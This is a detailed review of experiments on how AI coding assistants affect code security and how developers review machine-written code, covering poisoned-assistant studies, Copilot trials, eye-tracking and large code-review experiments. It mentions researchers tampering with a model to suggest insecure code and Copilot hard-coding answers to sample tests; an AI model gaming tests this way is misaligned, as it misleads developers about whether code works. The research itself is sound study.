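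It is harder to spot when an experiment could not have detected an effect, as in the later experiment by Mousavi and colleagues. They had 44 professional developers use Java's security libraries with and without a newer version of Copilot, and found no significant effect on security. But no solution in either group was fully secure. In the task of setting up an encrypted connection, nobody checked that the server's certificate matched its address, which lets an attacker impersonate the server. Because everyone made this mistake without Copilot, Copilot could not make it more common, and the experiment could not show whether Copilot would mislead a developer who knew better.

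Even in medicine, researchers often confuse "we found no difference" with "there is no difference." *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of them, the claim was based only on a non-significant result.

### Why the early experiments disagree

The three early experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
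|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47 (33 with assistant) | 58 (29 with assistant) | 25 (each worked both ways) |
| Language | Python, JavaScript, C | C | C |
| Tasks | Five short security tasks | One linked list | Sign-in and transactions |
| Time | Two hours in total | Two weeks | One hour per problem |
| Assistant | Free prompting in a side window | Completion in the editor | Copilot in the editor |
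| Measure | Secure, partly secure or insecure | Severe bugs per line | Share of listed vulnerabilities avoided |

Given the sample sizes, some of the disagreement may be due to chance, and the results contradict each other less than their abstracts suggest. The combined Stanford estimate was that the assistant halved the odds of a secure answer, but its interval just included no effect. The Waterloo intervals include substantial harm. Only *Lost at C* rules out more than a small increase in security bugs, and only for one task.

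None of the three experiments found a clear loss of security in C, including the Stanford one, where the C task was the only one of five without a clear loss. This fits the idea that assistants did more harm in Python and JavaScript, but the Stanford result adds little support because no participant directly copied the assistant's output in the C task. The difference may also be due to the type of task rather than the language, since the C problems involved a lot of memory management and the Stanford Python tasks depended on choosing the right library or handling file paths.

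The Waterloo transactions problem helps a little to separate the effect of task type from that of programming language, because it had web-style vulnerabilities in C. Nine of the 10 people with Copilot and seven of the eight without it left their code open to SQL injection. Four of the 10 with Copilot allowed access to files outside the intended directory, compared with seven of the eight without it. In the Stanford file task, by contrast, people with the assistant did worse, but the Waterloo numbers are too small to show that Copilot helped.

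Short completions may be easier to check than whole functions generated from a prompt, because they continue code that the programmer is already writing and has to understand. Someone who asks for a whole function may get one that uses an unfamiliar library, as happened in the Stanford signing task. However, none of the three experiments compared completion with free prompting on the same task.

**The definition of "insecure".** The linked-list code had nearly two severe bugs per function, so judging each function only as secure or insecure would have failed most of them in both groups and shown little difference. But counting bugs gives a missing null check the same weight as a more dangerous memory error. Egli and Balebako argue that inconsistent evaluation methods often produce conflicting findings about AI and code security. The measures in these experiments are too different to convert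 one experiment's result into another's.

Asare and colleagues think the most important difference is that each experiment tested a different tool. Model quality can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Stanford assistant used a more powerful model than the one in *Lost at C* and still had the worse result. How a model's code compares with what the same people would have written without it probably matters more. In *Lost at C*, the model was about as error-prone as the students on the linked-list task. On the Stanford encryption task, only two of the 14 people without an assistant wrote insecure code, so poor suggestions could do much more damage. This explanation fits the data best, but it rests on comparisons between experiments rather than on an experiment designed to test it.

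It does imply that better models should do less harm, even on the kinds of task where the Stanford assistant did badly. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. It analysed 159 developers, mostly freelancers, who built the login and link-management parts of a Python web application with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Among the 138 whose code worked, average security scores out of five were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The overall difference favoured AI but was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). About 19% of working submissions written with Gemini stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those written without AI.

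Using an assistant for Python web tasks therefore does not always make the code less secure. But Jost and colleagues changed the model, the participants and the task at the same time, so it is unclear which change made the difference. Comparing free with paid Gemini comes closer to isolating the effect of the model, and there was no statistically significant difference between those two groups (p = 0.68).

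## Professional developers given insecure suggestions

Most participants in the early experiments were students, and the researchers didn't control how often the assistants made mistakes. Three later studies observed working professionals. In one, the researchers made the assistant insecure on purpose, which comes close to measuring u, the share of vulnerable suggestions that users let through.

### An assistant made insecure on purpose

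*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 30 professional developers from three companies. They had programmed for ten years on average, and 12 worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten used a completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed. Ten used a chat-style tool, which returned a whole snippet for a request written in English, and ten had no AI tool.

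The researchers had tampered with the model behind both tools so that it suggested insecure code for the study's three tasks. They didn't tell participants about the tampering or that the study was about security, although the application in the scenario had to store social security numbers securely.

| Task | Insecure suggestion | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt social security numbers | A fixed key written into the code | Anyone who can read the code can decrypt the data |
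| | ECB, a mode that encrypts identical blocks of text identically | Patterns in the data stay visible |
| Fetch student records from a database | A query built from unchecked input | SQL injection |
| Find the IP address of a website | Unchecked input passed to the system's command line | An attacker can add commands of their own |

The next table shows how many developers had each fault in their finished code. The numbers in brackets show how many times the fault came from the tool's suggestion. One developer without a tool failed the encryption task.

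| Fault | Completion | Chat | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) | 2 of 10 |
| All four | 24 of 40 (13) | 34 of 40 (33) | 16 of 38 |

Chat users kept almost all the insecure suggestions. One of them did the website task without the tool, so the group saw at most 39 insecure suggestions, counting the two encryption faults separately. They let through 33, so u is at least 85% for these faults. The published results of the Stanford experiment are not detailed enough for this calculation.

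Oh and colleagues report significant differences between the groups (p < 0.0005). Their test statistics match a calculation that pools all 118 results as if they were independent, but each developer contributed up to four, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Testing each fault separately avoids this problem. Fisher's exact test comparing developers who used the chat tool with those who used no tool gives p-values of about 0.01 for the fixed key, 0.005 for the weak mode and 0.07 for command injection. On the SQL task, nine of the ten developers without a tool also wrote a vulnerable query, so neither tool could do much additional harm.

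The comparison with the no-tool group shows what professionals do when the assistant is wrong, but the sample was small and participants were paid $12 for tasks unrelated to their jobs. The comparison doesn't show that ordinary assistants make code less secure, because no ordinary assistant is wrong this consistently.

### Why developers kept the code

The chat users typically sent a short request, skimmed the logic of the reply, ran it and submitted it if the output looked right. Four of them had little confidence that they understood their own code. Only three departed from the insecure suggestions on any task, and their reasons varied:

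- One wrote her own code for the website task because she felt that starting with the tool had kept her from considering other solutions earlier. She also replaced the weak encryption mode, but kept the fixed key.
- A security specialist wrote a safe database query and tried to generate a random key, but ran into errors, ran short of time and went back to the fixed one. On the website task, this developer blocked two special characters in the input. Oh and colleagues counted the result as secure, but the published code still passes the input to the command line, where a semicolon would also let an attacker add a command.
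- Another security specialist rejected two suggestions because he doubted that the code would work. He said he would have used it if he had known the tool was reliable.

Doubts like his will probably fade as assistants improve, and so will the accidental protection they give against insecure suggestions.

Completion users kept fewer insecure suggestions, 13 compared with 33. The early experiments made no such comparison, so this is useful evidence. It doesn't show that completions are easier to check, though, because these users seem to have avoided many of the insecure suggestions without judging them. Most began by searching the web. When they pasted code from a page, the tool made no suggestion, and when they retyped it, they often ignored the suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write.

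Developers using code completion could also accept suggestions uncritically when they were stuck. One security specialist had chosen a sound encryption mode but accepted a weak one from the tool while fixing an unrelated error. He also accepted the constant key it suggested because he didn't want to work out the right key length.

The developers without a tool did better on encryption and on the website task, but apparently not because they were more careful. Four of them found the same web page, whose example used a random key and a secure encryption mode. On the website task, eight used a Python function that keeps input away from the command line by default, and they hadn't considered the dangerous option. The one person in this group who wrote a safe database query said they had done so by accident while fixing errors.

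### Security libraries with and without Copilot

Mousavi and colleagues told their 44 freelance developers in advance that they would assess both correctness and security. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without it. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, so 22 people did each task with Copilot and 22 did it without.

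One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server with Java's standard library. The other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through Google OAuth, which gives programs limited access to an account without the user's password.

| | Connection, with Copilot | Connection, without | Gmail, with Copilot | Gmail, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution worked | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
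| Average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Solution fully secure | None | None | None | None |
| Developer believed it was secure | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Developer believed it was insecure | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Everyone finished the connection task, but those with Copilot took about half as long. On the Gmail task, the share of working solutions was 45% without Copilot and 91% with it. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for experience and familiarity with the library (p = 0.007).

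Copilot made almost no difference to security. On the connection task, 18 people with Copilot and 19 without it chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify one. Counting an unspecified version as a fault is strict, since the danger depends on the Java installation's default settings. One person with Copilot and two without it wrote code that accepted any certificate, which lets an attacker pose as the server.

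All the Gmail solutions that the researchers assessed lacked the same three protections, whether or not they were written with Copilot. One is the "state" parameter, a value that ties Google's reply to the program's request. Only two solutions sent data over an unencrypted connection, and both were written without Copilot. Solutions classed as "not fully secure" ranged from those that omitted a recommended safeguard to those that switched off authentication.

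**Awareness.** Seven of the 44 developers mentioned security to Copilot, but five of them had simply pasted in the task description, which contained the word "securely". The other two raised it deliberately, with different results:

- One asked Copilot to review a working Gmail solution for security. Copilot recommended, among other things, storing credentials in encrypted files, and the developer ended the task without making the changes.
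- The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The first answer still contained all three of the connection faults that the researchers were looking for, including code that accepted any certificate. When the developer asked Copilot to double-check the security, it corrected that one.

Developers rated 62 of the 88 solutions as secure (31 written with Copilot and 31 without) and only 11 as insecure. They recognised insecure code less often with Copilot (3 times, compared with 8), but the difference was not significant. In the Stanford experiment, people with an assistant were more confident than those without one, whereas these professionals were about equally overconfident with and without Copilot.

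Copilot could have fixed some of the faults if the developers had asked. After the study, the researchers reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practice. It corrected 13 of 14 problems with the protocol version and added 42% of the missing checks that the certificate matched the server's address. For the Gmail task, its responses never mentioned the three protections that every solution lacked. A current model would probably do better, but somebody would still have to make the request or set up the tool to include it automatically.

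### Fourteen sessions with a coding agent

*From Preventive to Reactive* interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then observed 14 of them working with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The engineers had one to five years of experience. The study was qualitative, had no comparison group and recruited partly through professional contacts, so it illustrates how engineers can behave but not how common that behaviour is.

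The engineers could write a function that updates a user's profile, set up a new server project, or repair a function that sometimes saved uploaded files in the wrong user's folder. None of the task descriptions mentioned security.

None of the 14 put a security requirement in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant risks in the interview. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12 of 14, but the abstract and the other passages give all 14.) Only two engineers found security problems that the task had not pointed out:

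- One noticed that the agent's profile function took the user's ID from the incoming request without checking who had sent it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The task description had put the ID in the request, so the agent was following its instructions.
- The other finished the repair and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent raised denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system with traffic, and the engineer said he had not thought of them.

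The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

The engineers' omission of security is striking because the interview should have made them more likely to mention it. But they had little at stake. One said he was satisfied with his result for the study but would not have been in his job. Some may also have expected to deal with security later, and one said in the interview that this is what code review is for.

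The researchers conclude that AI tools lead developers to think about security when reviewing code instead of when writing it. Their study can't establish this, because they did not observe anyone working without AI. Developers also neglected security before these tools existed. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), the original report on the 20 students who built a registration function, none of the students who were given no security instruction thought they needed to store passwords securely.

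### Knowing about a vulnerability and looking for it

To stop a vulnerability, a developer has to know that such a vulnerability exists, check the code for it and fix what they find. Suppose that 80% of developers know about SQL injection, but only 10% of those check a particular query for it. At most 8% of developers will then stop it. Teaching the other 20% about SQL injection, without changing how often people check, would raise that maximum to only 10%, while getting everyone who already knows about it to check would raise it to 80%.

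No study has measured these shares separately, but there are examples of failure at each step.

Developers may accept insecure suggestions because they lack security knowledge. Before the lab study, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly students, of whom 82% reported some security experience. They asked everyone to point out the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code. About 41% found a fault in the handling of a key and 18% found one in the encryption, but only 8% found both. The respondents knew there was something to find, so failing to look can't explain most of the misses. In the lab, too, most of the security specialists were unfamiliar with good cryptographic practice.

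SQL injection is the clearest case of developers failing to check their code, because it is so well known. In the lab study, 26 of the 30 developers wrote a vulnerable query, including 10 of the 12 security specialists. The developers were more confident that they understood their code on this task than on the other two, because most of them worked with SQL regularly. In interviews afterwards, most of the specialists already knew about problems such as SQL injection, but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work because time was short.

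**Failure to act.** The Copilot user who asked for a security review had thought of security and checked for it, but then ignored the review. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A student asked ChatGPT about validating passwords, and the answer also recommended protecting stored passwords with BCrypt, a standard method. The student adopted every suggestion except that one. The student later claimed not to have been aware of security, but said that a company's passwords would have been a different matter.

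Explicitly asking developers for security helps with checking. Yardim and colleagues had 80 freelancers write password-storage code and told half of them to store the passwords securely. The instruction significantly improved security, even when participants were also told to use an AI tool. Studies from before AI assistants were common found the same effect.

But an instruction to think about security can't make up for missing knowledge. Jost and colleagues asked all their participants to pay attention to security. Depending on the group, 7% to 21% of the working programs were vulnerable to SQL injection, a far smaller share than in the lab study by Oh and colleagues, though the tasks and libraries were different. But 93% to 96% were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. The developers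 may have remembered to guard against SQL injection, the better-known attack, or their database library may have done it for them.

Even a specific warning doesn't always stop developers from accepting insecure suggestions. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelancers an AI assistant that recommended storing passwords with MD5, an outdated method that lets attackers test guesses very quickly. Of the participants who were told that the AI's recommendations were insecure, 32% still accepted a weak solution, believing it was secure and often saying so with confidence.

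There is little evidence that AI tools created the gap between knowing about security problems and checking for them. In both the lab study and the Copilot experiment, developers without a tool rarely checked either. The security of unchecked code depends on its source, whether that is an assistant, a web page or a library's default settings. In the Copilot experiment, 41 of the 44 connections rejected untrusted certificates, which Java does by default. None checked that the certificate belonged to the right server, which the programmer had to add.

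## What reviewers look at when told code is machine-written

Most of the evidence so far about whether developers check code comes from the finished program or from what developers said afterwards. Eye trackers record which parts of the code people spend time looking at. A few research groups have used them to study what changes when people believe a machine wrote the code.

### What an eye tracker measures

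*A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* (Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues, 2025) explains that most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and calculate the direction of gaze from the reflection. People see sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, so they keep moving their eyes as they read. Software divides the recording into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot for a fifth of a second or more, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Readers take in detail during fixations and very little during saccades. Researchers usually mark areas of interest, such as a function or a test, and add up the fixation time in each.

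A long total fixation time on an area suggests that a reviewer paid attention to it, but can also mean they found the code hard to understand. Saccade length is more ambiguous. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, treat short saccades as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, expected short saccades from reviewers who distrust the code and search it inefficiently.

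Both measures also depend on people thinking about what they are looking at, which they don't do when their minds wander. The recorded gaze position also tends to drift during a session, which can move a fixation to the wrong line. According to Grabinger and colleagues, most algorithms for correcting drift on source code are less than 70% accurate. Results are therefore more trustworthy for a whole function than for a single line.

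### Repairing Copilot's code with and without knowing its origin

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, most of them students, three small Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot. The participants had programmed for 5.5 years on average, but 12 had just finished an introductory Java course.

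The projects were a puzzle about finding the path through a grid with the lowest total, a calculator with buttons, and a program for managing a zoo. The researchers wrote prompts that led Copilot to introduce 12 bugs across the three projects, including one where the code for creating a lion gave it feathers.

Participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code, and they could use Copilot. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about where it came from.

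Of the 14 people in the uninformed group, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote the code, even though the session began with a tutorial that covered Copilot. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. In the interviews, participants described some of the bugs as mistakes no human would make, such as in the grid puzzle, where Copilot had hard-coded the answers to the sample tests. But by then everyone knew an AI had written the code, and most of the uninformed group had worked on the same bugs without guessing this.

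The informed group repaired more bugs and seems to have worked harder:

| Average | Informed | Uninformed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Uses of code-tracing features | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Time in saccades | 2.3 s | 1.7 s | 0.076 |
| Total fixation time | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Length of one fixation | 0.49 s | 0.44 s | 0.090 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
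| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Uses of the clipboard | 7.8 | 11.3 | 0.017 |
| Time reading the instructions | 49 s | 67 s | 0.029 |

Code-tracing features are editor commands that search for a name or jump to where the program defines or uses it. Tang and colleagues interpret more tracing and more time in saccades as greater search effort, but neither difference meets the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They call results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 "partially significant".

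They also compared the groups on about two dozen measures. If knowing the origin made no difference, two or three would still have p-values below 0.10 by chance. About ten did, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them, although several overlap, such as the two fixation measures. None would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

One group repaired about 6.9 of the 12 bugs per person, and the other about 5.4. The p-value implies a 95% interval for the difference of about 1 to 26 percentage points, so the benefit could be large or negligible.

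Tang and colleagues suggest that informed participants had a better idea of which mistakes to expect. But the informed group also used Copilot nearly twice as often, so some of the extra repairs may have come from the tool. The experiment can't separate noticing a bug from fixing it. And because the researchers picked faulty code, it can't show whether informed people become suspicious of correct code too.

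Tang and colleagues recommend labelling AI-generated code. The idea is reasonable to test, but this result is not enough to support the recommendation. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, a much larger experiment, found no effect of a label.

### False labels on human-written code

Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers used no AI-generated code, so that its quality would not affect the comparison. They adapted the files from versions of two open-source projects that predate Copilot and ChatGPT.

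In two of the four files, the researchers falsely labelled one or two pieces of code as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented chatbot. The label gave a date and the supposed prompt, and the editor highlighted both the label and the code below it. The researchers asked participants to imagine working at a company that allowed AI-generated code as long as developers labelled it. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given piece of code labelled and others saw it unlabelled.

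Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The main estimate of the label's effect is 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 39% more fixation time (e^0.33 ≈ 1.39), with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%. The effect varied with the code:

- For very short or simple pieces, the label made little difference.
- For six lines with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds to a typical 15, or 33%.
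- For the 25-line piece, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that the effect grows with complexity. This is plausible, but they used only seven pieces of code and did not deliberately vary complexity. The 60% is the largest of seven uncertain estimates, so it probably overstates the effect even for code of that kind.

One participant, a game developer, gave a possible reason for the pattern. The developer would assume a person had a reason for writing something strangely complicated, but would not give an AI the same benefit of the doubt.

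A simpler explanation is also possible: the highlighting and prompt, which the unlabelled code lacked, may have held readers' attention regardless of who they thought had written the code. To isolate the effect of believing that an AI wrote it, the researchers would have needed an equally prominent label naming a human author.

Saccade length hardly changed. The estimate was about 1% longer, with an interval from about 7% shorter to 10% longer. Khojah and colleagues therefore say that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but were no more thorough. Saccade length is a narrow measure of thoroughness, because someone who reads a function twice at the same pace makes saccades of the same length both times. Still, the result suggests that reviewers did not switch from skimming to close reading when they saw the label.

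In the interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 said they looked for different things in labelled code, depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. The eye-tracking data showed no consistent difference between people who changed their criteria and people who did not.

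Reviewers are not very reliable judges of their own neutrality. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 students judged human-written pull requests, some of which were falsely labeled as machine-written. Only four students said they would consider whether a machine had written the code. Yet in their comments, the students called the supposedly machine-written changes worse 23 times and better 8 times.

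The reviewers' decisions were less biased than their comments. They accepted 78.0% of the pull requests labeled as machine-written, 79.7% of those with a man's name and picture, and 84.4% of those with a woman's. The difference across the three groups was statistically significant, but the 1.7-point gap between machines and men could be due to chance.

### Whether longer looking finds more faults

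Khojah and colleagues put faults into all four files to make the reviews realistic, but they did not measure whether anyone found them, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The extra time is therefore not evidence of better detection. Reviewers may have spent it finding bugs, reading the prompt or wondering why the code was so complicated.

Other eye-tracking experiments did score the reviews, but they were too small to settle the question. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students were asked to accept or reject six changes to a Java charting library, and the experimenters varied whether each change was marked as high or low priority. The students spent longer on high-priority changes (449 seconds vs. 406, p = 0.04) and judged 70% of them correctly, compared with 63% of the low-priority ones.

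The difference in accuracy was not significant, but its margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the extra time could have helped quite a lot or not at all. There is also reason for some caution about the paper, because part of its methods section seems to describe a different experiment.

Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. This doesn't show that looking longer causes people to find bugs, since someone who has just spotted one will probably keep looking at it.

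Bertram and colleagues had ten students review six changes to the same charting library, and randomly named either a person or an automatic repair tool as the author of each change. The students took almost the same time with either label, about 350 seconds. But they looked more at the code when they thought a person had written it, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had. They judged 65% of the machine-labelled changes and 60% of the human-labelled ones correctly, but with ten people that difference means very little.

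If professionals also turn to the tests when they see an AI label, they may find bugs they would overlook when reading the code, but tests can also miss vulnerabilities, as they did in the experiment by Fulton and colleagues. Khojah and colleagues supplied no tests, so they could not have observed this shift.

In all of these experiments, participants knew their job was to examine code. People look much less carefully at suggestions that appear while they are programming. *An Eye for AI* (Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz, 2026) tracked the eyes of 35 professionals and students as they worked with an assistant. The participants never looked at about half of its suggestions and spent an average of 0.9 seconds on each of the others. They used fewer than a quarter of the suggestions they looked at. The average includes suggestions they dismissed at a glance, so they may have spent longer reading the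 ones they accepted.

### Using the prompt as a guide

Khojah and colleagues included prompts mainly to make their labels look realistic, but 14 of the 32 participants used them in their reviews. Five treated the prompt as a requirement, moving their eyes between it and the code to check that the two matched. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both.

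Showing the prompt could help because reviewers often struggle to work out what a change is for. The students in the experiment by Huang and colleagues named the match between description and code as one of the main things they checked. One of the labelled functions shows how a prompt could help with this. Here it is in simplified form:

```python
# Prompt: "... for interval celsius to kelvin"
def to_kelvin(celsius, interval=False):
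    """Convert a temperature in Celsius to Fahrenheit."""
    if interval:
        return celsius
    return celsius + 273.15
```

The description mentions Fahrenheit, but the prompt and the calculation are about Kelvin, so a reviewer who compares them can see the description is wrong. The prompt also helps explain the `interval` option. A difference of 10 degrees Celsius is also a difference of 10 kelvin, so the function correctly returns an interval unchanged.

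Seeing the prompt can also help reviewers find problems with the request itself. One participant wrote in a review that the prompt was unclear, and said that AI makes things up when prompts are unclear. Another asked the supposed author whether a mismatch was intentional. Reviewers could also see that nobody had asked for security, which is useful because developers in earlier experiments rarely asked for it.

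But a prompt is little help in finding requirements its writer forgot. If the program should reject temperatures below absolute zero, the function above has a bug, but nothing in the prompt would lead a reviewer to notice it. The insecure profile function in *From Preventive to Reactive* did what its instructions asked, so comparing the two would not have exposed the vulnerability.

Even a prompt that mentions the right requirement may make a fault harder to see. In the Stanford file task, for example, a reviewer who had read the request to stay inside `/safedir` would have found a check that seemed to satisfy it but was easy to bypass. People who read the prompt first may be especially likely to miss such a fault, because they start with an idea of what the code does and may read it less critically. This is a guess, because Khojah and colleagues did not compare how many faults each group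 found.

Their prompts were also unusual because the code already existed, so the researchers had to invent a short request for each piece. A real change may come from a long conversation in which the developer corrects the assistant several times, and the last message alone could be very misleading. Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping the whole conversation outside the code, where reviewers can open it if they need it. This would avoid cluttering the file, but reading a long conversation takes time that a reviewer could spend on the code.

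Tang and colleagues also connect the prompt with better reviewing. The code comments in their projects served as Copilot's prompts, and participants often looked back and forth between comments and code. The researchers conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, but their figures seem to show the opposite. They report a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments in the informed group (0.233 compared with 0.179, p = 0.093), which would mean relatively less time on the prompts.

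A ratio of about 0.2 would also mean everyone spent about five times as long on the comments as on the code. This is hard to believe in a repair task, so the researchers may have inverted the ratio. In any case, its correlation with repair success was only 0.10 (p = 0.066), which is weak evidence that reading the prompt helps.

A better test would give reviewers the same faulty code with and without the prompt, and score what they find. Some faults should contradict the prompt and others should involve requirements it leaves out, because the prompt could easily make one kind easier to find and the other harder.

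## AI labels and code complexity in two large review experiments

Khojah and colleagues found that reviewers look longer at code with an AI label, but most eye-tracking experiments were too small to show whether labels change what reviewers decide. Two larger experiments give better evidence. In one, 385 developers accepted or rejected a suggested fix. They accepted wrong fixes more often when the code was complex, but an AI label made no detectable difference. In the other, 447 engineers at Microsoft rated pieces of code and their authors. They gave lower ratings when the author had a junior title, but not when the author had used AI.

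### Accepting or rejecting a suggested fix

Neha Singh, Francesco Sovrano, Vincent Hellendoorn and Alberto Bacchelli ran the first experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. It deals with a common step in code review, in which somebody responds to a reviewer's comment on some lines of a pull request by proposing replacement lines. On platforms such as GitHub, others can accept the proposal with a single click. Participants reviewed a set of changes that included one such proposal and decided whether to accept the proposal.

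Each participant worked under only one condition. The code had low or high complexity, the proposed fix was labeled as written by a human or by an AI, and the fix was correct or incorrect. The label applied only to the fix, not to the whole pull request.

High complexity significantly increased false acceptance. The label had no statistically supported effect on any kind of decision, and there was no good evidence that the effect of complexity depended on the label.

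If half the participants saw an incorrect fix, about 96 people judged one in complex code and about 96 judged one in simple code. A difference between groups of that size usually has to reach 12 to 14 percentage points to be statistically significant, unless nearly everyone makes the same decision, so the observed effect of complexity was probably at least that large.

The margin of error for the label's effect on false acceptance is about 14 points, so the experiment shows that complexity matters but not that it matters more than the label. The margin for how much the label's effect varies with complexity is about 28 points, and Singh and colleagues treat any such differences as exploratory.

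*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers in real projects adopted code suggestions from human reviewers more often than those from AI agents, by 39.9 percentage points. This may be because the AI suggestions were worse. In a sample of unadopted AI suggestions, the most common reason for not adopting them was that the code was wrong (28.7%).

### Why complexity might lead people to accept

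Singh and colleagues hypothesized that complex code increases mental load and uncertainty, which makes reviewers rely more on rules of thumb and on whatever suggestion is already available. To check a fix properly, a reviewer has to keep in mind what the code did before, what the comment asked for and what the new lines do in each case. When nested conditions create too many cases to follow, the reviewer has to decide on some other basis, such as whether the fix looks like an answer to the comment.

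Uncertainty alone would not explain why people accept the fix instead of rejecting it. They may do so partly because accepting takes one click, while reviewers who reject a fix usually feel obliged to give a reason, which is hard without understanding the code. The comment may also make the fix look safer than it is by suggesting that somebody has already found the problem.

A rise in false acceptance doesn't prove this explanation, though. Suppose that reviewers of simple code accept 80% of correct fixes and 30% of incorrect ones. If complexity makes it harder for them to tell the two apart, those shares might become 70% and 40%. If it makes them more willing to accept any fix, the shares might become 90% and 45%. False acceptance rises in both cases, but only the second fits the idea that people rely on what they are offered. The distinction matters because a reminder to be careful might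 help people who accept too readily but would do little for people who can't follow the code.

Independent evidence gives some support for the role of mental load. *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance* predicted that larger and more complex changes would increase mental load and make reviews worse. In its experiment, 50 software developers reviewed smaller changes more effectively. But those with greater working memory capacity did better only on certain kinds of defects. If limited memory were the main reason reviewers miss defects, greater capacity would probably have helped with more kinds.

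Singh and colleagues recommend that review tools flag complex code and encourage more deliberate decisions. A warning might make reviewers slow down, but would not make the code easier to understand. Splitting a change into smaller parts seems more likely to help, although a small change can still involve complicated logic.

### The Microsoft experiment

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested whether information about an author changes how reviewers rate identical code. In October and November 2025, they recruited 447 full-time software engineers at Microsoft, most of whom reviewed code at least a few times a week. Each engineer reviewed the same four short changes, for a total of 1,788 reviews.

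Three of the changes came from earlier experiments and had seeded bugs, four in one and two in each of the others. The fourth was a function for finding the winner of a game of tic-tac-toe, which an AI had generated and which had no seeded bugs. Another function worked out how many small boxes were needed to reach a given total, using as many big boxes as possible first. Each big box counts as five small ones, and the function ends like this:

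```java
total = total - (bigBoxesWeCanUse * 5);

if (small <= total)
    return -1;

return total;
```

After the first line, `total` is the number of small boxes still needed. The function should return −1 only when there are too few small boxes, but because of `<=` it also returns −1 when there are exactly enough. For example, it returns −1 for a total of 20 with three big boxes and five small ones. The change came with two tests that use the same total, one with seven small boxes and one with three. Both pass because neither has exactly enough small boxes.

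The researchers attributed each change to one of four invented engineers, two at Level 1, the most junior grade, and two at Principal. At each grade, they randomly chose one engineer to be labeled as an AI user. That engineer's change description ended with "AI was used to assist with code generation", and the other's ended with "No AI was used in generating the code". The labels had no icon or highlighting. The researchers also shuffled which engineer had supposedly written each piece of code.

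After each review, participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, and answered questions about how competent and lazy the author seemed. The AI label had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. For the author's competence, the estimated effect was −0.034 on a standardised scale (95% interval −0.130 to 0.061). Leaving out the tic-tac-toe function made little difference.

The author's job title did affect ratings. Participants rated Level 1 engineers as less competent than Principal engineers (by 0.178, p < 0.001) and their code as less effective (by 0.148, p = 0.001). The separate code ratings differed by 0.18 for quality, 0.14 for readability and 0.12 for security, which are small differences on a five-point scale. The title affected senior and junior reviewers about equally.

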